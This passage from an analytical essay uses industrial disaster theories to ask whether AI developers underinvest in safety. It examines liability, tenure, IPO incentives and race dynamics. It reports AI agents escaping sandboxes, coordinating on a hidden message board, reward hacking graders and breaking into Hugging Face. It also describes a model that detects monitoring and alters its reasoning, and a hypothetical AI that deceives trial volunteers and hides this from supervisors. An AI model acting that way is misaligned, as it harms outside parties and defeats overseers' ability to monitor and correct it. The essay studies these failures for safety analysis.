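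But TEPCO could have learned from other places. One list includes 12 tsunamis more than 10 meters high in and around Japan since 1498, or about one every 43 years. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France, and regulators made all 19 French nuclear stations reassess their defenses. Japanese experts knew about this but did not rigorously reexamine Japan's plants. The lack of feedback explains why TEPCO's experience did not alarm it, but not why the company failed to follow up its own calculation.

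### Did TEPCO think the disaster was impossible?

Acton and Hibbs see no single reason for the neglect, but they think the most important may have been that many people in the Japanese nuclear industry believed a severe accident was impossible. One executive told them the industry expected to restore grid power within about half an hour of losing it. Plants were well protected against earthquakes, which are frequent in Japan, but poorly against tsunamis. These facts fit disaster myopia, including its claim that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples.

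Evidence from another Japanese nuclear plant supports the same conclusion. Onagawa, about 75 miles north of Fukushima, escaped serious damage. Its owner and Japanese safety officials credit an engineer who knew the local history of tsunamis and insisted before construction on a site that was higher and farther from the sea.

Disaster myopia predicts that the estimated risk falls as the last disaster recedes into the past, but TEPCO's estimates of tsunami height rose from 3.1 meters to 5.7 in 2002 and to more than 15 in the 2008 simulation. Its engineers were learning more about the hazard over that time. The evidence fits a narrower version of the theory, in which managers set aside a new result because it contradicted something they had long taken for granted.

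Normalization of deviance has less support. It requires a series of warning signs that pass without harm, and here there was only one calculation that nobody followed up. TEPCO had a history of ignoring rules. In 2002 senior executives resigned after the company and NISA confirmed that staff had failed to report changes to plants and had falsified records for more than a decade. At Fukushima Daiichi, someone had falsified the results of a leak test on a reactor's containment. These practices fit normalization, but they concerned the condition of equipment and had little to do with the height of a tsunami.

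The account by Acton and Hibbs has no evidence for or against the short-tenure explanation, because it does not cover how long TEPCO's managers stayed in their jobs or how the company paid them. The neglect lasted 40 years, through several generations of managers. Each manager may have left the problem to the next, or all of them may have believed there was no problem.

### Unlimited liability and a government rescue

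Japan places no limit on nuclear operators' liability for accidents, which is very unusual. According to Acton and Hibbs, plant owners apparently asked for this rule to show people living nearby how confident they were in the plants' safety. A company that feared an accident would be unlikely to ask for it, so the request is evidence of overconfidence.

In 2012 the Japanese government rescued TEPCO, putting in 1 trillion yen and taking a majority of its voting shares so that it could keep operating and paying compensation. TEPCO might have expected such help, because Japan's nuclear liability law already allowed the government to assist an operator that faced a very large bill. But the existing shareholders still lost most of their investment.

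Limited liability in the broad sense therefore applied to TEPCO, but it is less clear that this affected the decision. If a flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Had TEPCO expected to bear only a fifth of the cost, eliminating the risk would still have been worth $20 million a year to it. France upgraded the flood defenses of its 19 nuclear stations over seven years for 110 million euros, or about 6 million euros each. Defenses against a 15-meter tsunami might well cost more, but waterproofing some rooms or moving a few generators uphill would probably have been worthwhile for TEPCO even if the government covered most of the loss.

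Other Japanese companies faced the same liability rule and did more. By the time the tsunami struck, the owner of the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles to the south, had built a wall around the plant's seawater pumps and finished sealing one of the two pump pits. The sealed pit stayed dry, which saved the cooling for two of the plant's three emergency generators. Onagawa's owner was a smaller company than TEPCO, so in Shavell's model it should have had less reason to protect its plant. The liability rule may still have led all of them to spend less than was best for society, but it can't explain why TEPCO did less than the others.

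TEPCO's reaction to its 2008 simulation has more than one possible explanation. Managers who thought a severe accident impossible would have doubted the result, but so would managers who accepted the danger and did not want to pay for a wall. Minutes or cost estimates from 2008 might settle the question if they showed whether managers discussed the simulation's reliability or the price of acting on it.

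### Where the regulators come in

Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which concluded that the accident was "clearly 'manmade'" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (quoted in beSpacific's *Report*). None of the five explanations covers collusion. The commission attributed the root causes to organizations and regulation rather than to the competence of individuals. Acton and Hibbs agree that NISA was too close to the industry, but they give more weight to the belief that a severe accident could not happen.

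Investigators also disagreed about the plant's operators. A separate government-appointed committee criticized them for delays in emergency cooling, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised them. Acton and Hibbs think it is unfair to blame the operators much, because by the time they could have known that cooling had failed at the first reactor, its fuel was about to be damaged. If that is right, the decisions that mattered were the ones TEPCO and NISA had made years earlier.

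Regulators also missed chances to make both firms spend more. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the Texas City refinery because valves on another unit did not discharge to a safe place, and it listed a flare as one acceptable remedy. It withdrew the citation in a settlement two years later and never went back to check. In February 2011 NISA allowed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to run for another ten years without reassessing the danger from tsunamis. These failures explain why the firms were free to spend too little, though not why they chose to.

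## Do AI developers misjudge the risk of a catastrophic accident?

Outsiders have much less evidence about AI developers than investigators had at Texas City, where they could read years of budgets, bonus formulas and internal warnings. AI developers publish little about what they spend on safety, and they have not yet caused a catastrophe that anyone could investigate.

### What developers publish about safety spending

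Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most direct figure. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power (compute) for its AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that one safety measure, watching its models for dangerous behavior, adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run them.

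These two figures measure different things, and both come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's figure covers one week, which ended the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

Outsiders have tried cruder measures of safety effort. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts the safety papers among each company's publications, but its author calls the link between that count and real effort dubious. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on safety practices instead of spending, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

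None of these measures can show underinvestment. Suppose two developers each spend 6 percent of a $10 billion research budget on safety, and each has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. The first could halve that chance by spending another $100 million a year, which would avoid $500 million of expected harm. The second has already used its best ideas, so spending the same amount would lower the chance only to 0.95 percent and avoid $50 million, which is less than it would cost. Only the first developer underinvests, although both spend the same share.

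Benchmarks from other industries have the same weakness. In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain level of capability. The figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. That would be a good guide only if a dollar spent on safety reduced nuclear and AI risk by similar amounts.

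The right amount of safety research also depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what would be lost by delaying development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 14 percent. If the chance starts at 75 percent, the same policy cuts it to 51 percent. These results depend on assumptions about how much each unit of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

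Better disclosure would at least show how developers use their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute in a database that auditors can check, and publish how much of it goes to capability research. Outsiders would still need an estimate of the risk to judge whether the remaining compute was enough.

### Leaders who expect a disaster

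Several leaders of AI developers have publicly treated catastrophe as a serious possibility, whereas disaster myopia predicts that they would consider it too unlikely to think about. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent at an Axios event in September 2025.

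The head of an oil company would probably not say anything like that about a refinery. The theory also depends on people forgetting an earlier disaster, and AI hasn't had one.

OpenAI has also acted on a danger it had not confirmed, which a manager who treats small chances as zero would not do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. It tightened the controls on Astra's development while it was still testing the model.

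Some critics suspect that the warnings are partly motivated by commercial interests. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of these views are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Safety rules could protect the companies from that competition. Zvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, an October 2026 newsletter post, that companies using the risk as marketing would not discourage their own employees from talking about it. He also reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing faster AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. However, people who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff, and they no longer influence its budget.

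Even sincere estimates like these do not show whether developers judge the risk of a particular test correctly, because they cover what AI as a whole might do over many years. A chief executive can believe there is a 25 percent chance of disaster and still assume that the next test is safe.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found three in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, also during tests. Both companies run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and they switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability.

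Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had guarded its tests as carefully as its other work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training of its best models, which it considered the highest-risk work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a company-wide security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on the outside tester to set up the environment for those evaluations correctly, and the tester had left an internet connection open.

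The developers' leaders expected AI to be dangerous but misjudged where the danger would first appear. The managers at Texas City made a similar mistake when they expected deaths but watched the workers more closely than the equipment. The leaders' mistake was not disaster myopia, because they had neither forgotten the danger nor treated its probability as zero.

If developers with such high estimates still spend too little on safety, the reason is probably not that they underestimate the risk. Suppose a company would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe and thinks a safety program would cut the chance of one from 25 to 14 percent, as in Gan's model. The program is worth up to $110 billion to that company. If it refused to pay $10 billion for the program, it would have to be expecting a smaller loss or worrying about its competitors.

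### No record to learn from

Nobody can calculate a base rate for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. In a forum post, ptd claims that a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage and was arguably the worst AI attack so far. That claim is unconfirmed, and even if it is true, one loss isn't enough to calculate a rate.

A longer record would not help much either, because developers keep replacing their systems, whereas a refinery stays broadly the same from one year to the next. If a developer replaces its model every six months, each model's record ends before it can show much about the risk. Six months without a catastrophe cannot rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that the model would cause an average of six a year.

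Developers can also misjudge a new model's risk by relying on the record of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it got out of the sandbox and published them on the public website GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. Earlier models had given up on that step, so their good record was not evidence that the sandbox would contain a more persistent model.

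AI developers can learn about smaller failures much faster than refinery managers, who would wait centuries for similarly good evidence about a blast wall. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The company found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers use.

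Developers can also make a dangerous system on purpose and study it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded, or could have rewarded, cheating. In simulations, that model attacked computer systems to get a high score, while several of the company's public models behaved much better in the same situations. The experiment suggests that fixing flawed exercises reduces the danger, though the company ran it on its own models and another AI model simulated the systems under attack.

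This kind of feedback has limits, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. According to Tom's Hardware, the share of bad outcomes in one OpenAI safety test fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with Astra. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and the model had begun to detect when it was being watched and to change its explanations. A low rate of bad outcomes is therefore weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it would be for the earlier model.

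Developers also don't always check the feedback they have. When OpenAI reviewed old training records after the attack, it found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the model mainly responsible. It also estimated that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running in July. Anthropic began searching for incidents of its own only after OpenAI disclosed one. A lack of feedback explains why developers don't know the chance of a catastrophe, but it is a weaker excuse for missing these smaller events, which were visible in the companies' own records.

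### The warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, lists several warning signs before the break-in. Many involved agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The company meant to keep these agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared software server.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
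|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | The shared server crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
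| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the test within six hours |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, more than six weeks after the first of these signs and two weeks after the decision to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

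METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

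The break-in harmed a real company, and it was also a near miss for something worse. Hundreds of agents had obtained passwords and access to another company's systems while trying only to get a better grade. Activity on the message board dropped sharply on July 13, after many of the agents' runs had ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended when they did. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and was changing its passwords, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until July 20.

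In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people became more careful after a near miss only if they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, took that view of the attack on her blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it "a major warning shot". OpenAI's report describes the attack as a critical shift in computer security, but also as an outlier that needed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The second description is more reassuring and may well be accurate, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the repairs of July 5 and 6.

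### Had the developers got used to the signs?

In December 2025, months before these incidents, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the AI industry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on his site, Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on language models' output, especially when the models act as agents. He thinks system designers should treat the model as unreliable and put security controls around it.

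Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* gives examples from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies acknowledge that attackers can hide instructions in text that a model reads (prompt injection), and that their products may leak data or run harmful code, but competition pushes them to release the products anyway. Rehberger argues that people then mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security, and skip precautions such as sandboxes and human approval to save time. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it did serious economic harm.

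Some of what Rehberger describes is closer to disaster myopia, because it depends on attacks that have not happened. He also writes mainly about products and the people who trust them, while the 2026 incidents happened during tests. His examples show that companies sell products with known weaknesses, but a company that discloses a weakness and still sells the product may have weighed the risk sensibly.

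The June 27 decision fits normalization better. Staff saw agents doing something OpenAI had not allowed, identified the test responsible and let it run. The July repairs resemble NASA's response to the burned O-ring on the shuttle's 17th flight, when managers fixed the specific fault they had found and kept flying. Information also got lost on its way to senior managers, as it had at NASA.

But the sequence took less than two months, and normalization usually takes longer. NASA spent years replacing one standard with a looser one, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the company rewrote its rules to allow what the agents had done. Hindsight also makes the June decision look worse. Security staff deal with many alerts that lead to nothing, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed.

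Cheating by models is a stronger candidate. AI models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In its report, OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models, and says that a clever shortcut is sometimes exactly what a developer wants. Like the foam that struck the shuttle, the problem already belonged to a familiar category, so one more case would not have seemed alarming, even though the same tendency drove the attack on Hugging Face.

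Anthropic's account contains similar evidence. The company attributes its incidents partly to its models explaining away evidence that they were acting on the real internet, and partly to their recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It had already described both faults in the reports it publishes with new models. In some cases, human reviewers had also dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing exercises faster than it could check them.

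### Pauses before and after

The same documents can also be read as showing that developers noticed problems, stopped work and told the public. An organization that had come to accept these problems as normal would not usually do that.

After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the hacking test, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and it stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks.

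These pauses were expensive, but they are weak evidence against normalization because they came after an accident. NASA also stopped flying the shuttle after *Challenger*. Pauses that a developer makes before anyone outside the company is hurt are more informative, and there were some in 2026.

In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model from internal use after the model evaded restrictions, and restored limited access only after adding monitoring. Marshall's managers, by contrast, waived their own launch constraint for six flights in a row.

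OpenAI stopped one model for this kind of behavior, but at around the same time its on-call staff let another group of agents continue. This suggests that the company had not made a habit of accepting such behavior, and that its response depended on which team saw it. Staff could still develop that habit if they came to see each pause as a formality before work resumed.

The disclosures also count in the developers' favor, although OpenAI controlled much of what outsiders could see. It chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that METR had far less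 access than the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The limits on METR's work matter most for the decision on June 27 to let the test continue. OpenAI's report covers that decision in one sentence and does not explain the staff's reasoning. They may have seen agents misbehave so often that it no longer worried them, or they may not have known what hundreds of cooperating agents could do. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly questioned the people who were on call that day, whereas the Rogers Commission could question Thiokol's engineers under oath about the night before the Challenger launch.

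## Do AI developers have enough to lose from a catastrophic accident?

A developer that judges the risk correctly may still spend too little on safety, for the same reasons as an oil company. Its managers may expect to leave before an accident happens, or its owners may expect other people to bear most of the loss. Competition may also matter more than it does for refineries, because each developer is trying to build the most capable model first and may be overtaken if it slows down.

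### Founders who stay

The argument about short tenure depends on managers changing jobs every few years, but most of the people who run the main AI developers helped found those companies.

| Developer | Head | In charge since | Ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2021 | He and six other founders own about 10 percent and control 50.1 percent of the votes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2019 | He received no shares in the 2025 restructuring, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the board |
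| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 2010 | He runs a division of Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 2023 | He controls its parent company, SpaceX |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2004 | He holds a majority of the votes with a minority of the shares |

How much longer chief executives will stay matters more than how long they have served, and founders with enough votes can largely decide how long they stay. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that any four of Anthropic's seven founders decide how to cast the controlling vote. Their control is incomplete because an independent trust elects four of the seven directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

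The argument also assumes that the accident will probably happen under a successor. That is nearly certain at the plant with the 1-in-1,000 yearly risk. But if an AI developer's yearly risk were 5 percent, someone who ran it for ten years would have a 40 percent chance of an accident during their tenure. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Someone who believes that can't assume the accident will happen after they leave.

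Short tenure therefore explains little about top leaders' decisions. It may still help explain decisions by the research managers below them, who can move to a rival within a year or two.

### Selling shares before the accident

A founder can also reduce their stake in the company's future by selling shares while keeping the job. When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $280 million at the offering price of $83, but each founder kept more than 98 percent of their holding, worth about $20 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling more. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, but employees could sell up to a tenth of their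 shares on the first day.

An owner who sells half their shares halves both their loss from an accident and their share of the cost of prevention, so the sale doesn't by itself make them care less about safety relative to profit. As with a manager's tenure, the incentive changes when the company pays for safety before the sale but gets the protection afterward.

Suppose delaying a model would cost a $1.5 trillion company $20 billion now, but would remove a 1 percent chance, in each of the next five years, of losing the whole company. The delay would avoid about $75 billion of expected loss, so owners who plan to keep their shares for five years should support it. Owners who plan to sell after one year would count only $15 billion of that loss and should oppose the delay, unless buyers can see the danger and would pay less for the shares. With the listing, the argument about short horizons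 therefore applies again to employees and outside investors. It will also apply to the founders if they sell many of their shares once they are allowed to.

A public company must also report results every quarter, and among ordinary American firms, injury rates were higher at firms that only just met profit forecasts. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the company must pay its bills even if it delays a model. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months, or about $190 million a day. Its revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a long pause could strain its finances.

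On the other hand, the listing gave Anthropic the money to survive a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The offering and a private share sale added about $105 billion, so it could pay more than three years of bills at that rate.

OpenAI has put off its own listing. Sam Altman called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public and cited the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said the company could be ready in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). While it stays private, OpenAI avoids the quarterly forecasts, but it still has to persuade investors to keep funding it.

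### How much of a $10 trillion loss could a developer pay?

OpenAI closed the first part of a funding round in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. If an AI accident did $10 trillion of harm, the harm would be eight times that valuation.

| What victims could claim against | Amount | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
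|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the valuation it sought in September | $1.4 trillion | 14% |
| OpenAI at its November valuation | $1.25 trillion | 12.5% |
| Anthropic at its offering price, counting staff options | $1.5 trillion | 15% |
| Anthropic if the accident halved its value | $0.75 trillion | 7.5% |
| Anthropic's cash after the listing | About $0.24 trillion | 2.4% |

The lower rows are more realistic because much of a developer's value comes from investors' hope of future profits, which would shrink if its model caused a disaster. BP's share price more than halved after Deepwater Horizon, even though BP still had oil fields it could sell.

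In Shavell's model, if OpenAI had $1.25 trillion to lose from a possible $10 trillion accident, it would stop spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent $8 of expected harm.

By contrast, both companies could probably pay for an accident that did $100 billion of harm, as BP paid for its spill, so limited liability would give them little reason to neglect it. Their owners also have a lot of their own money at stake. If OpenAI had a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that destroyed the company, halving that chance would be worth about $6 billion a year to its shareholders. Limited liability therefore explains the neglect of the largest accidents but is a poor explanation for the neglect of smaller ones.

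Insurance probably can't cover the damage that an AI developer couldn't pay for itself. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of the loss from an accident would also fall on competitors. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, much as a power company gets only part of the benefit of trimming the trees along its section of a shared grid.

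Gabriel Weil, a law professor, points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could still bankrupt every company responsible. Developers would die in an extinction too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it. But a founder who accepts a 1 percent chance of dying this way in return for great wealth imposes the same chance on about 8 billion other people, which is 80 million expected deaths. The founder also has less reason to stop for their own safety if a rival would build the same system anyway.

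### What the law makes developers pay for

American law mostly requires someone harmed by an AI system to prove negligence. Weil thinks this would be extremely difficult, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and courts don't count not building the system as a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a developer could take every established precaution and owe nothing for a disaster it causes.

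Courts could instead apply strict liability, as they do to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. This remains a proposal, which Weil argued for again in February 2026 in a Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

The states have focused on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of OpenAI's value. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in January 2027.

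The European Union has gone further toward strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

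The directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury and damage to personal property. A company could not use it to claim for a break-in by an AI model, such as the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face in July. Developers can also usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence might cover many of the ways an AI model could fail. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

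### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer risked.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, at a cost of $100,000 each. If a court found that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive $20 million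 in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

Weil would combine this with strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. The requirement is meant to give a more cautious insurer a say in deployment, which would help if a developer's managers underestimate the risk. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover the losses itself. If Anthropic is right about the insurance industry's capacity, a high enough requirement would effectively ban the most dangerous models.

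American courts could not easily award such punitive damages now. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. He thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation, which would also let developers know in advance what they might owe.

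A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil concedes that this is hard but argues that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same estimate earlier, before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't show that a jury's estimate would be accurate. If the jury put the risk at 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion.

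Weil's article responds to one by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidize useful research directly. He also rejects their suggestion of an arrangement like the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee the safety of a very capable AI model.

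The most serious weakness is that the scheme depends on small accidents happening first. If only one in ten systems as dangerous as the one in the clinical trial led to a lawsuit, the developer of such a system would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts would have to make the award ten times larger to correct this. Weil accepts that liability would not work well if developers expected small accidents to be rare.

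Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that warn of a disaster without preventing the disaster itself. A company could stop its AI system from lying to volunteers by checking every message it sends them, without reducing the system's tendency to deceive people. Weil would therefore base the damages on how far precautions against the small harm would also prevent the large one. That seems the right principle, but it requires the court to know even more about how the system works.

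### Cutting safety to win a race

Liability also doesn't cover the pressure that developers put on one another. If Meta publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out an unsafe one, Weil says no court could plausibly hold Meta liable.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled that pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

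A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e, called enmity, is how much the team dislikes losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that adds a little safety benefits only if it wins, which has probability 1/n. Each unit of added safety also lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = es/μ, so each team chooses s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that is more than 1.

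If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − Δ, which is worth doing if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. With μ set to 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Average chance of disaster, capabilities public |
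|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The main result is that more teams and more enmity generally make a disaster more likely, especially when cutting safety affects who wins more than skill does. More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about one another's capabilities or their own, because a team that knows it is slightly ahead also knows that too much caution could lose it the race.

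The teams in the model underinvest in safety because they can't trust one another to be careful. They all judge the risk correctly, would suffer the harm and don't expect to leave early. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 when capabilities are unknown, compared with 0.5 if both could commit to full safety.

The leading developers resemble the public case, since they publish benchmark scores and sell their AI systems to anyone who wants to compare them. But the model is a thought experiment that its creators did not test on data. It leaves out regulators and courts, and it assumes one race with one winner, while developers compete for customers year after year and some customers will pay for safety. It also assumes that only the winning AI can cause a disaster, which may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

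### Promises to slow down

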